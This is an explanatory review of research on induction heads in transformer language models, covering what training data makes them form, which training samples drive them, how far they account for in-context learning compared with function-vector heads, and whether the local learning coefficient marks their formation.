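To measure repetition, Aoyama and colleagues define two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence, and reliability is the share of those repeats whose next token also repeats. Take this sequence:

> A B C D E F A B E F

The last four tokens have all appeared before, so the frequency is 4/10. B follows the second A and F follows the second E, as they did earlier. The second B has a new successor and the second F has none, so the reliability is 2/4.

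In one experiment, researchers selected 64-token pieces of natural text so that between 30% and 100% of them contained a repeated pair. Prefix-matching scores rose more steeply and ended higher when more pieces contained one, but the rise began at about the same time. At 30%, no induction heads formed within the billion tokens of training.

For finer control, they generated artificial text in which tokens followed one another roughly as in natural text, but with a set frequency and reliability in the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 models on different combinations. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that didn't is approximately:

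$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Induction heads need a reliability of about 0.89 to form when the frequency is 0.01, about 0.37 when it is 0.1, and about 0.16 when it is 0.9. Models trained on text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 formed induction heads, but models trained with these values swapped did not, although both kinds of text contain equally many repeated pairs. We would expect this if the heads form in response to how much they lower the loss.

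Other properties of the text mattered only near the boundary. Aoyama and colleagues tested this with fully synthetic languages, where they controlled how common each token was, whether a token affected the next one, and whether tokens fell into categories with similar successors. When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, no language produced induction heads. When both were 0.9, every language in which tokens affected their successors did. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the only language that did had tokens that affected their successors, fell into categories, and followed a Zipf distribution.

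The results are harder to interpret for languages in which tokens didn't affect their successors. Even when repeats were frequent and reliable, no head in models trained on these languages had a high prefix-matching score. Yet some heads had high copying scores, and the models partly learned to continue repeated pairs, though the researchers don't know how.

The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for training, sequences of 1,024 tokens have a frequency of about 0.46 and a reliability of about 0.14. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.21, but models trained on this text still formed induction heads. The likely reason is that the artificial text spread repetition evenly over all tokens. In natural text, when names and technical terms recur, they are followed by the same tokens far more reliably than most words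 are, and an average doesn't show this difference.

Frequency and reliability also differ greatly between collections of text. At the same length, The Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models, has a frequency of about 0.67 and a reliability of about 0.54.

### Does earlier formation make a better model?

Aoyama and colleagues also compared when induction heads formed with the model's final loss. They trained every model on a billion tokens and measured its loss on 64-token pieces of text, so that models with long contexts had no advantage. As the batch size rose from 4 to 64, the heads formed after fewer steps and the final loss fell. Beyond 64, the final loss rose again, and beyond 128 the heads hardly formed any earlier. Varying the context size gave a similar V-shaped curve.

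Their explanation is that a larger batch makes each step more accurate, but only up to a point. With a fixed amount of text, it also means fewer steps, and eventually the harm from this outweighs the benefit of the extra accuracy. Batch size affects both the heads and the final loss, so the curve doesn't show that early formation is itself good or bad for the model.

### Tracing a head back to its training text

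These experiments varied the statistics of whole datasets. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the individual pieces of training text that contribute most to a particular head. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. They chose a strong induction head and a window of training that included its formation. For the 14M model, the window ran from step 1,000 to step 1,999.
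2. They defined a probe, a number that measures how well the head does its job. It is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences.
3. They estimated how much each training sample in the window raised or lowered the probe. The 14M model's window contained 1,024,000 samples.
4. They retrained the model with roughly the top tenth of samples either removed or repeated, keeping the random seed and the order of the data the same. For comparison, they removed or repeated equally many random samples.

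The third step uses an influence function, which estimates how a quantity would change if one training sample counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *f* is the probe, *L*(*z*) is the loss on sample *z*, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. All derivatives are with respect to the chosen head's weights only. Training on *z* moves the weights in the direction that lowers *L*(*z*), and if this also raises *f*, the influence is positive. *H* corrects for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction.

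Suppose the head had a single weight, with a slope of 2 for the probe, a slope of −0.6 for the loss on the sample, and a second derivative of 4. The influence would be −2 × (1/4) × (−0.6) = 0.3. For a real head, *H* is too large to invert directly, so Chen and colleagues used an approximation built from smaller matrices.

Removing the high-influence samples delayed or weakened the induction heads in all four models, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. In-context learning, measured by later-token loss, changed along with the heads. The method also worked for previous-token heads.

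The timing of the windows conflicts with the claim that model size doesn't matter. The 14M model's head formed mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000, but the 160M model's head had a score of about 0.5 by step 800, even though both models had the same number of samples per step. Aoyama and colleagues' smallest models had 50 million parameters, so their equation may not hold for much smaller models.

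### Which samples matter most?

The top 10% of samples with positive influence account for up to half of the total. The highest-ranked for the 14M model include LaTeX, program code, database rows and XML files in which long strings of characters repeat almost unchanged. Some are junk, such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. Such text gives an induction head many chances to predict the next token correctly, though data cleaning might well remove it as useless.

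The same samples matter for different induction heads. Those selected for one head in the 14M model had about ten times as much influence on the model's other induction heads as on most of its remaining heads.

Short repeats don't fully explain the ranking. Chen and colleagues built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the selected samples, and matched it for subject area and predictability. Adding these samples helped less than adding the selected ones. Longer repeats may explain some of the difference, since the head can correctly predict nearly every token when a long string repeats unchanged.

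They also tested whether the patterns were enough without the original text. They gave the 2,000 most influential samples from the 14M model to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. The table shows the effect of adding this text shortly before or during the heads' formation.

| Pythia model | Synthetic samples added | Head score without them | Head score with them | Relative change |
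|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +11% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +16% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +10% |

The absolute gains are only about 0.05. They were measured at the end of a short training interval, so they show that the heads developed faster but not whether they stayed stronger. Templates from the 160M model's own samples raised its score by less than 3%. The useful patterns therefore aren't specific to one model size, but the result depends a lot on which templates the researchers use.

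In small amounts, synthetic text worked better than natural high-influence samples. With 100,000 samples, natural text worked better, probably because the synthetic templates provided too little variety.

### Is there a triggering example?

Chen and colleagues found no sign that special text seen just beforehand sets off the sudden formation of induction heads. When they divided the window into intervals of 100 steps, high-influence samples were spread evenly across them, with no cluster before or during the jump.

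Even spacing is not very surprising, because developers normally shuffle training text, so every interval contains a similar mixture. Two further experiments are more informative. In one, the researchers replaced the high-influence samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with high-influence samples from earlier or later in training. The replacements all worked better than random samples.

In the other experiment, they ignored a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction scores still rose. This makes sense if the useful signal is spread over a lot of text. Each Pythia step uses 1,024 sequences, so the remaining 5% is about 51 sequences, or roughly 100,000 tokens, many of them repeats. According to the equation of Aoyama and colleagues, cutting the batch to a twentieth of its size should multiply the number of steps needed by 20<sup>0.37</sup>, or about three. The equation is only a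 rough guide for such a small model, but it also suggests that the smaller batch would delay induction heads rather than prevent them from forming.

The deletion experiments support the same conclusion. Removing the top tenth of samples leaves at least half of the positive influence in place, and heads in models trained without those samples eventually reached scores similar to those in ordinary training. Repetition as a whole seems to be necessary, but no single document does, nor does the most repetitive tenth of the data. When Aoyama and colleagues trained on text in which 70% of the pieces had no repeated pair, no heads formed.

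Chen and colleagues conclude that the model steadily accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, and that high-influence samples help it get there sooner. This fits the explanation that the circuit's parts improve slowly at first and then help one another improve quickly, which can produce a jump without any change in the data. However, their experiments don't measure the threshold directly.

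The retraining results are stronger evidence than the influence scores, because the formula for the scores assumes the model is at a minimum of its loss, which isn't true in the middle of training. The formula also leaves out any effect a sample has on the induction head through the previous-token heads.

The timing of induction patterns in training can still matter even if no particular text does. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly tokens in these patterns influence one another at different points in Pythia's training. This influence began to grow at around step 128, peaked at around step 30,000 and then declined. In a separate small model, they gave induction patterns more weight during different periods of training. The extra weight sped up the heads' formation much more when it began as the circuit was starting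 to form than when it came earlier. These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who changed where the samples came from rather than when induction patterns counted most.

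## Does it cause in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers, meaning better predictions at later tokens. They hypothesized that the same kind of head completes approximate patterns as well as copying literally, and can predict B after A if something like A was followed earlier by something like B. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

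"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six arguments. The table shows the paper's rating of how strongly each one supports the claim that induction heads provide *most* in-context learning. A dash means the paper gives no rating.

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and in-context learning appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
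| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| The same heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The heads' mechanism ought to help at later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

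The coincidence in time is by itself only weak evidence of causation, because something else could cause both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might learn to combine heads in different layers during the phase change, which would allow induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form together. Large models have more heads, so they have more room for such mechanisms.

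The ablations are much stronger evidence. In small models without MLPs, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablations are also easiest to interpret in these models because, apart from a rescaling, the logits are the sum of each head's contribution and a term that depends only on the current token. Any use of earlier text must therefore come from the heads.

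MLPs make ablation results harder to interpret. Removing a head can disturb an MLP's input and damage a computation the head had no part in. An MLP might also need only one of two similar heads, so removing either one changes little. Olsson and colleagues didn't run ablations on their large models because of the compute required. Larger models have more heads to test, and each test takes longer. They estimate that the total compute grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times as large would need about 10,000 times as much.

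For large models, they instead offered examples of three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the usual tests for induction heads. One mainly copies text literally. Another, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attends to the word in the earlier versions that should come next in the translation. The third handles lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25% expected by chance. These examples make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

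### Letting a single layer do induction

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to give keys the information about the previous token that a one-layer model lacks. They mixed each key with the one before it and call the result a smeared key:

$$\hat{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ turns into a share between 0 and 1. If the share is close to 0, the key at B's position is almost the same as A's ordinary key. A later query for A then matches the key at B's position, so the head can attend to B without a previous-token head.

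With smeared keys, a one-layer model went through the phase change and gained in-context learning, as measured by its loss on later tokens. A two-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues trained no deeper models with smeared keys.

The one-layer result shows that access to the previous token through the keys is enough to produce the improvement, without a general ability to combine layers. But the model can use that access for other purposes, so the experiment doesn't prove that induction accounts for the whole gain. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. They accept that larger models may have additional mechanisms, and that the main mechanism may change later in training.

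### Later evidence for the claim

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova removed heads from two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured performance on few-shot tasks. They selected the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average over other text. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

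In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in Q A Q A, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, it had to sort pairs of words into four classes, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The prompt contained ten examples for the letter task and 20 for the word task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model | Intact | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
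|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Words, Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Words, InternLM2-20B | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the letters and 25% on the words. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is only about ten heads, but removing them lowered accuracy on the letters by more than 30 percentage points.

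To test whether the induction pattern itself mattered, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed a token similar to the current one. In the word task, for example, the heads could no longer attend from one fruit to an animal that had followed another fruit. In most settings, this hurt Llama-3-8B's performance nearly as much as removing the heads. It hurt InternLM2-20B's performance more than removing them did, and blocking the pattern in 3% of heads reduced its accuracy on the letters to 61.2%. A likely reason is that a blocked head attends elsewhere and copies misleading information, while a removed head only contributes its average output.

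They also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring how much the models gained from seeing ten examples instead of none. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8% of the gain, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task with the induction heads removed, the model did worse with ten examples than the baseline without examples, so the loss exceeded 100% of the gain. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

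These experiments show that the models depend on the selected heads. They don't show that induction is the only mechanism involved, as Crosbie and Shutova point out, or that every selected head contributes through induction alone.

Chen and colleagues changed the heads during training by removing or repeating influential text. In-context learning weakened or strengthened along with the heads. They measured in-context learning on Wikipedia articles, as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50. They consider the result direct causal evidence, though they accept that a hidden common cause might explain both changes.

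A common cause is a serious possibility because the text removed or repeated in these experiments is highly repetitive. It could train other parts of the model to use repetition at the same time as it trains induction heads. A general improvement is a less likely explanation, since the added training data barely changed overall loss or factual recall. The experiments cover only small models and later-token loss, so they don't directly test few-shot tasks.

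### Function-vector heads

Few-shot tasks often require more than finding a token and copying it. If the prompt pairs several words with their opposites, the model has to work out the task and then produce an opposite that may not be in the prompt. Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, each with colleagues, found that models form a compact description of such a task, called a function vector. Adding it to a model's internal activity can make the model perform the task without examples. The attention heads that carry this description are called function-vector heads.

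Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task, and measured how far this restored the right answer:

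$$S_{FV}(h) = f(\tilde{p} \mid h := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here *p̃* is the shuffled prompt, *ā* is head *h*'s average output on intact prompts, and *f*(…)[*y*] is the probability of the right answer *y*. If the replacement raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the head scores 0.2.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are related. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Removing induction heads therefore also removes some heads that help carry the task description.

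They dealt with this by removing up to 20% of heads of one kind while keeping the top 2% of the other. They tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples each, and used separate tasks to select the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, while removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads. The difference increased with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally.

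Later-token loss gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the model's advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues saw in small models. They removed heads one at a time from models trained on much less text, and most of their clearest results came from models without MLPs. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

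Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison in three models with about 3 billion parameters: an ordinary model, one grown by duplicating layers, and a looped model, which runs text through the same block of layers more than once. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the in-context-learning score. On both measures, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

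They also measured the loss at each position after removing 9% of heads. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount early and late in the text, while removing induction heads raised it more at later positions. The score is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, so it doesn't change when both rise equally. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for predicting late tokens.

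Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training. Many function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which then partly replaces induction.

### Training without a reason to copy

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tests what happens when training doesn't reward induction. The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the text. In A B C A B D, for example, the loss on the second B is ignored because A B appeared earlier, but the loss on the second A still counts because C A is new.

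This removes the reward for copying and also discourages induction. Whenever A returns and the next token counts toward the loss, that token has never followed A before, so predicting an earlier successor of A is always a mistake. The researchers call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

HAPAX ignored 31.7% of tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A third model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen positions ignored, reached 93.5%, so the HAPAX model's low accuracy wasn't due to having fewer tokens to learn from. By the end of training, its accuracy was still 66% lower than the ordinary model's in relative terms.

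In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, and they did so suddenly. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and it took about 1,800 steps. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

The researchers then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks in which the model must generate an answer, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples, and a model could do well by copying answers without understanding the task. The researchers therefore ran another version that left out any example with the right answer.

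| Average accuracy (%) | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, standard examples | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All tasks, right answer left out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard examples | 39.2 | 9.4 |
| Three sentence-level tasks, right answer left out | 4.7 | 18.1 |

When the right answer wasn't available to copy, the ordinary model lost its large advantage on the sentence-level tasks, and the HAPAX model did significantly better on 26 tasks and significantly worse on two. The two models began to improve on these tasks at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads and concept induction heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and its few-shot performance still depended on the function-vector heads.

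A stricter version also ignored pairs that closely resembled earlier pairs, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It ignored 52.5% of all tokens and reduced copying accuracy by 89%. When the right answer was left out, this model beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly, even though it learned from far fewer tokens.

The same experiments show that the jump in the usual later-token loss score, which compares the 500th token with the 50th, mostly reflects the ability to continue repeated text. In the ordinary model, the later token's advantage rose suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found, while in the HAPAX model it got worse during training. When the researchers used only texts in which neither token could be predicted by copying an earlier pair, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden rise, and the two models didn't differ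 significantly.

Learning to copy is still very useful to a language model. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's loss on ordinary text was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model trained with random positions ignored. The few-shot results are also limited, because the HAPAX and ordinary models were both weak at many of the tasks and the main comparison uses one run of each. However, two more seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

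### Matching by class

Many few-shot tasks have their answers in the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies such a task in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" after a complaint about a restaurant and "foo" after a description of a pleasant evening. It ends with a new sentence for the model to label.

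The circuit they found resembles the induction circuit, but it matches classes of sentence instead of tokens:

1. About twenty *writer* heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the position of the label after it. They do for a sentence's class what a previous-token head does for a token.
2. About ninety *reader* heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with the classes stored at the labels, attend to the labels that match and copy them. Gao and Gao describe these as, in effect, induction heads that match on a class.
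3. Other late heads and MLPs help turn what the readers have collected into a prediction.

To test whether the class determines where the readers attend, they replaced one example's sentence with one from the other class but kept its label. In Qwen3-4B, one of the models, this lowered the margin (the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one) by 2.87 nats. Inserting only the changed keys at the label positions in the reader layers reproduced 2.35 nats of the drop. A different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. When they swapped the labels instead, the effect came mostly through the values, as we would expect if the heads copy the label itself.

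The circuit also has parts that the standard account of induction lacks. Duplicate-token heads detect whether any label has occurred twice. If one has, a signal makes the readers attend less to the first token and more to the labels. Otherwise, the readers mostly attend to the first token and retrieve nothing useful, which Gao and Gao call the null action. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six.

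Another group of about two dozen heads suppresses whichever label came last. Removing them from Qwen3-4B raised the margin by 1.39 nats on average, but also made the model favour the most recent label.

No single head is essential. Removing the twenty strongest readers together lowered Qwen3-4B's margin by 0.74 nats, while removing any one of them lowered it by at most 0.09 nats. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so at least seven heads must contribute to a margin of 1.3 nats.

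The heads that do well on random repeated tokens aren't necessarily the ones that cause in-context learning. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores kept the readers' attention on the first token, and removing them raised the margin by about a nat. Crosbie and Shutova found that removing such heads from Llama-3-8B greatly hurt performance, including on tasks with arbitrary labels. The two experiments used different models, prompts and measures, and it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results.

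Gao and Gao also examined checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models. The ability to copy a repeated label came first, then the null action, and finally the readers' preference for the right class. The 1-billion-parameter model never developed readers with this preference and never learned the task. The order alone doesn't show that retrieval by class required simple copying.

### Do the results conflict?

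Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the experiments by what they measured and what they changed.

| Intervention | Models | Later-token advantage | Few-shot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing single induction heads | Up to six layers | Falls sharply | Not measured |
| Smeared keys | One and two layers | Appears, or appears earlier | Not measured |
| Removing or repeating influential training text | 14M to 160M | Falls or rises with the heads | Not measured |
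| Removing 1–3% of heads by induction score | 8B and 20B | Not measured | Fall sharply when the labels are in the prompt |
| Removing induction heads but keeping function-vector heads | 70M to 7B | Falls in models above 345M | Hardly fall in models above 1B |
| Training that discourages copying | 1B | Worsens | Similar on average, better when the answer isn't in the prompt |

For later-token loss, the original claim is well supported in small models without MLPs. In larger models, there is good evidence that induction heads contribute a lot to the lower loss at later tokens, but not that they account for most of it. The HAPAX results also suggest that much of this reduction comes from repeated text, which makes the claim less surprising.

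How much a few-shot task relies on induction heads depends on whether the answer is already in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova's labels, such as "Foo" and "Bar", were always in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label can solve the task. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt, so a description of the task is more useful than a token to copy. Crosbie and Shutova also didn't exclude function-vector heads from the heads they disabled, so some of the harm they saw may have come from disabling those.

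Removing induction heads from a trained model shows which tasks depend on them, but the model might have been able to learn those tasks another way. Preventing the heads from forming during training shows what a model can learn without them.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps function-vector heads to develop. Some heads do change from one role to the other, but function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, where induction was much weaker, so they don't require a sudden, strong rise in induction. Weak induction might still help, since HAPAX didn't eliminate prefix matching. Some of the remaining prefix matching may come from the random starting weights. When the researchers gave an untrained model the output of a trained layer with previous-token heads, its highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads in later layers that produced this rise were among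 those that became strong induction heads in ordinary training.

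## Can the shape of the loss mark its formation?

Researchers have to know what induction heads do before they can use the prefix-matching score to date the formation of an induction circuit. Someone who doesn't know what to look for might still be able to tell from the shape of the loss that something is forming.

If we change a trained network's weights slightly, the loss may rise or stay the same. In an attention head, for example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves all the attention scores unchanged. Which changes are harmless depends on what the network computes, so a new circuit should alter how much the weights can vary without raising the loss.

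### How much freedom do the weights have?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this freedom. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many different weights can produce the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's coefficient to the neighbourhood of a single solution. Take weights *w*\* at a local minimum of the loss, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume usually follows a power law:

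$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the LLC. For some losses the formula also needs a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε, which changes more slowly than ε^λ.

Suppose the loss is (*u* + *v*)², which depends only on the sum of the two weights. It stays below ε when *u* + *v* is between −√ε and √ε. In a fixed neighbourhood these points form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *u*⁴, it stays below ε when *u* is between −ε<sup>1/4</sup> and ε<sup>1/4</sup>, so λ is 1/4. The table compares both losses with an ordinary bowl.

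| Loss | Low-loss weights | LLC | Volume when ε becomes 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | Disc | 1 | 16 times smaller |
| (*u* + *v*)² | Strip | 1/2 | 4 times smaller |
| *u*⁴ | Interval | 1/4 | 2 times smaller |

In a bowl, every weight adds 1/2 to the LLC, while a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. The LLC therefore works like a count of the weights that matter, in which those that matter only slightly count for less. It is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve a small excess loss.

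The LLC doesn't measure how steep the bowl is. The low-loss region for 100*u*² is ten times narrower than for *u*², but both regions shrink at the same rate, so λ is 1/2 in both cases.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from a random walk:

1. They start at the trained weights *w*\* and record the loss.
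2. They take many small steps. In each one, the gradient on a batch of data pulls the weights towards lower loss, a spring-like force pulls them back towards *w*\*, and random noise pushes them in an arbitrary direction.
3. They average the loss over the walk, subtract the starting loss, and multiply the difference by a constant.

With step size η, the walk and the estimate are:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right] + \text{noise}, \qquad \hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\overline{L(w_t)} - L(w^*)\right]$$

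The constant *n*β sets how strongly the loss counteracts the noise, and γ is the strength of the spring. If the noise can move the weights far while raising the loss only a little, the estimate is low. Without the spring, a long enough walk with tiny steps would give exactly 1/2 for *u*² and 1/4 for *u*⁴.

With the spring, the settings affect the answer. For a loss of *au*², a long walk gives:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta\, a}{2n\beta\, a + \gamma}$$

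In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used *n*β = 30 and γ = 200 for a small language model. With those values, the estimate is 0.12 when *a* is 1, 0.38 when *a* is 10 and 0.48 when *a* is 100. The true LLC is 1/2 in all three cases, so in practice the estimate partly reflects steepness.

Researchers usually choose the settings by trial. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for example, describes trying many step sizes to find a range over which the estimate stays flat. This guards against walks that blow up or fail to settle, but a stable estimate can still be wrong. Lau and colleagues report accurate estimates in networks whose true coefficients mathematicians have worked out, but nobody knows the true values for transformers. Wang and colleagues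 trust only the order of their estimates, such as which of two heads has the higher coefficient.

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one, so the walk could move away to weights with lower loss. A strong spring prevents this and stabilises the estimates, but there is no theory of what they then measure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the spring as "ad-hoc" and proposes another measure of volume that needs no spring and far fewer samples.

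### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. The model has two layers with eight attention heads each, no MLPs and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Training ran for 50,000 steps of about 100,000 tokens each and took about six hours on one graphics processor. Estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200 hours.

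To divide training into stages, the researchers smoothed the curve of estimates and looked for plateaus, where its slope was at or near zero. They measured the slope against the logarithm of the training step because changes slow down as training goes on. The result depends on these choices, on how far apart the checkpoints are, and on how flat a plateau has to be. But once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without any information about what the model is learning.

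There were four boundaries, and therefore five stages, which they call LM1 to LM5. They then checked what else changed in each stage.

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token scores rose in two first-layer heads |
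| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Previous-token scores kept rising, prefix matching rose in two second-layer heads, and in-context learning, measured by later-token loss, improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no major change |

The induction circuit therefore formed in LM3 and LM4, between about 0.7 and 1.7 billion tokens. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) study the same model's sensitivity to its data and use checkpoints at steps 9,000 and 17,500 for the ends of these two stages. Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts that prefix matching starts to rise after only about 1,400 steps, another sign that the equation doesn't apply to very small models.

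The boundaries match the circuit's development well, but the LLC alone couldn't have identified the circuit. Hoogland and colleagues needed the usual attention scores to find out what LM3 and LM4 were. They also accept that other changes may have happened that their measures missed or that were too small to affect the LLC.

No characteristic shape signals induction either. The LLC fell during LM3, just before the induction heads formed, but it also fell between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer model, which has no earlier layer for an induction head to use. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their two-layer runs, but Wang and colleagues report that some of their runs had no LM3. All of those runs still produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head.

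The exact boundaries also depend on the sampler. When Wang and colleagues measured the LLC on other collections of text, the fall during LM3 flattened out for some and ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 for others. They think this was probably because they had raised *n*β from 23 to 30, rather than because the text was different.

### A coefficient for each head

Wang and colleagues also estimated an LLC for every head in this model by letting only that head's weights move. In the first layer, two of the heads are previous-token heads and one is a current-token head, which attends to the current position. In the second layer, two are induction heads. The researchers call the other eleven *multigram* heads, because they mainly help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "neither … nor".

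The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. Four clustering methods all separated the two induction heads from the other six heads in the second layer. The grouping was less clear in the first layer. When set to form two groups, the methods put one multigram head together with the previous-token and current-token heads, and they differed in which head they split off next. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye. The same groups mostly fitted three further training runs, though in one a previous-token head ended up in the wrong group.

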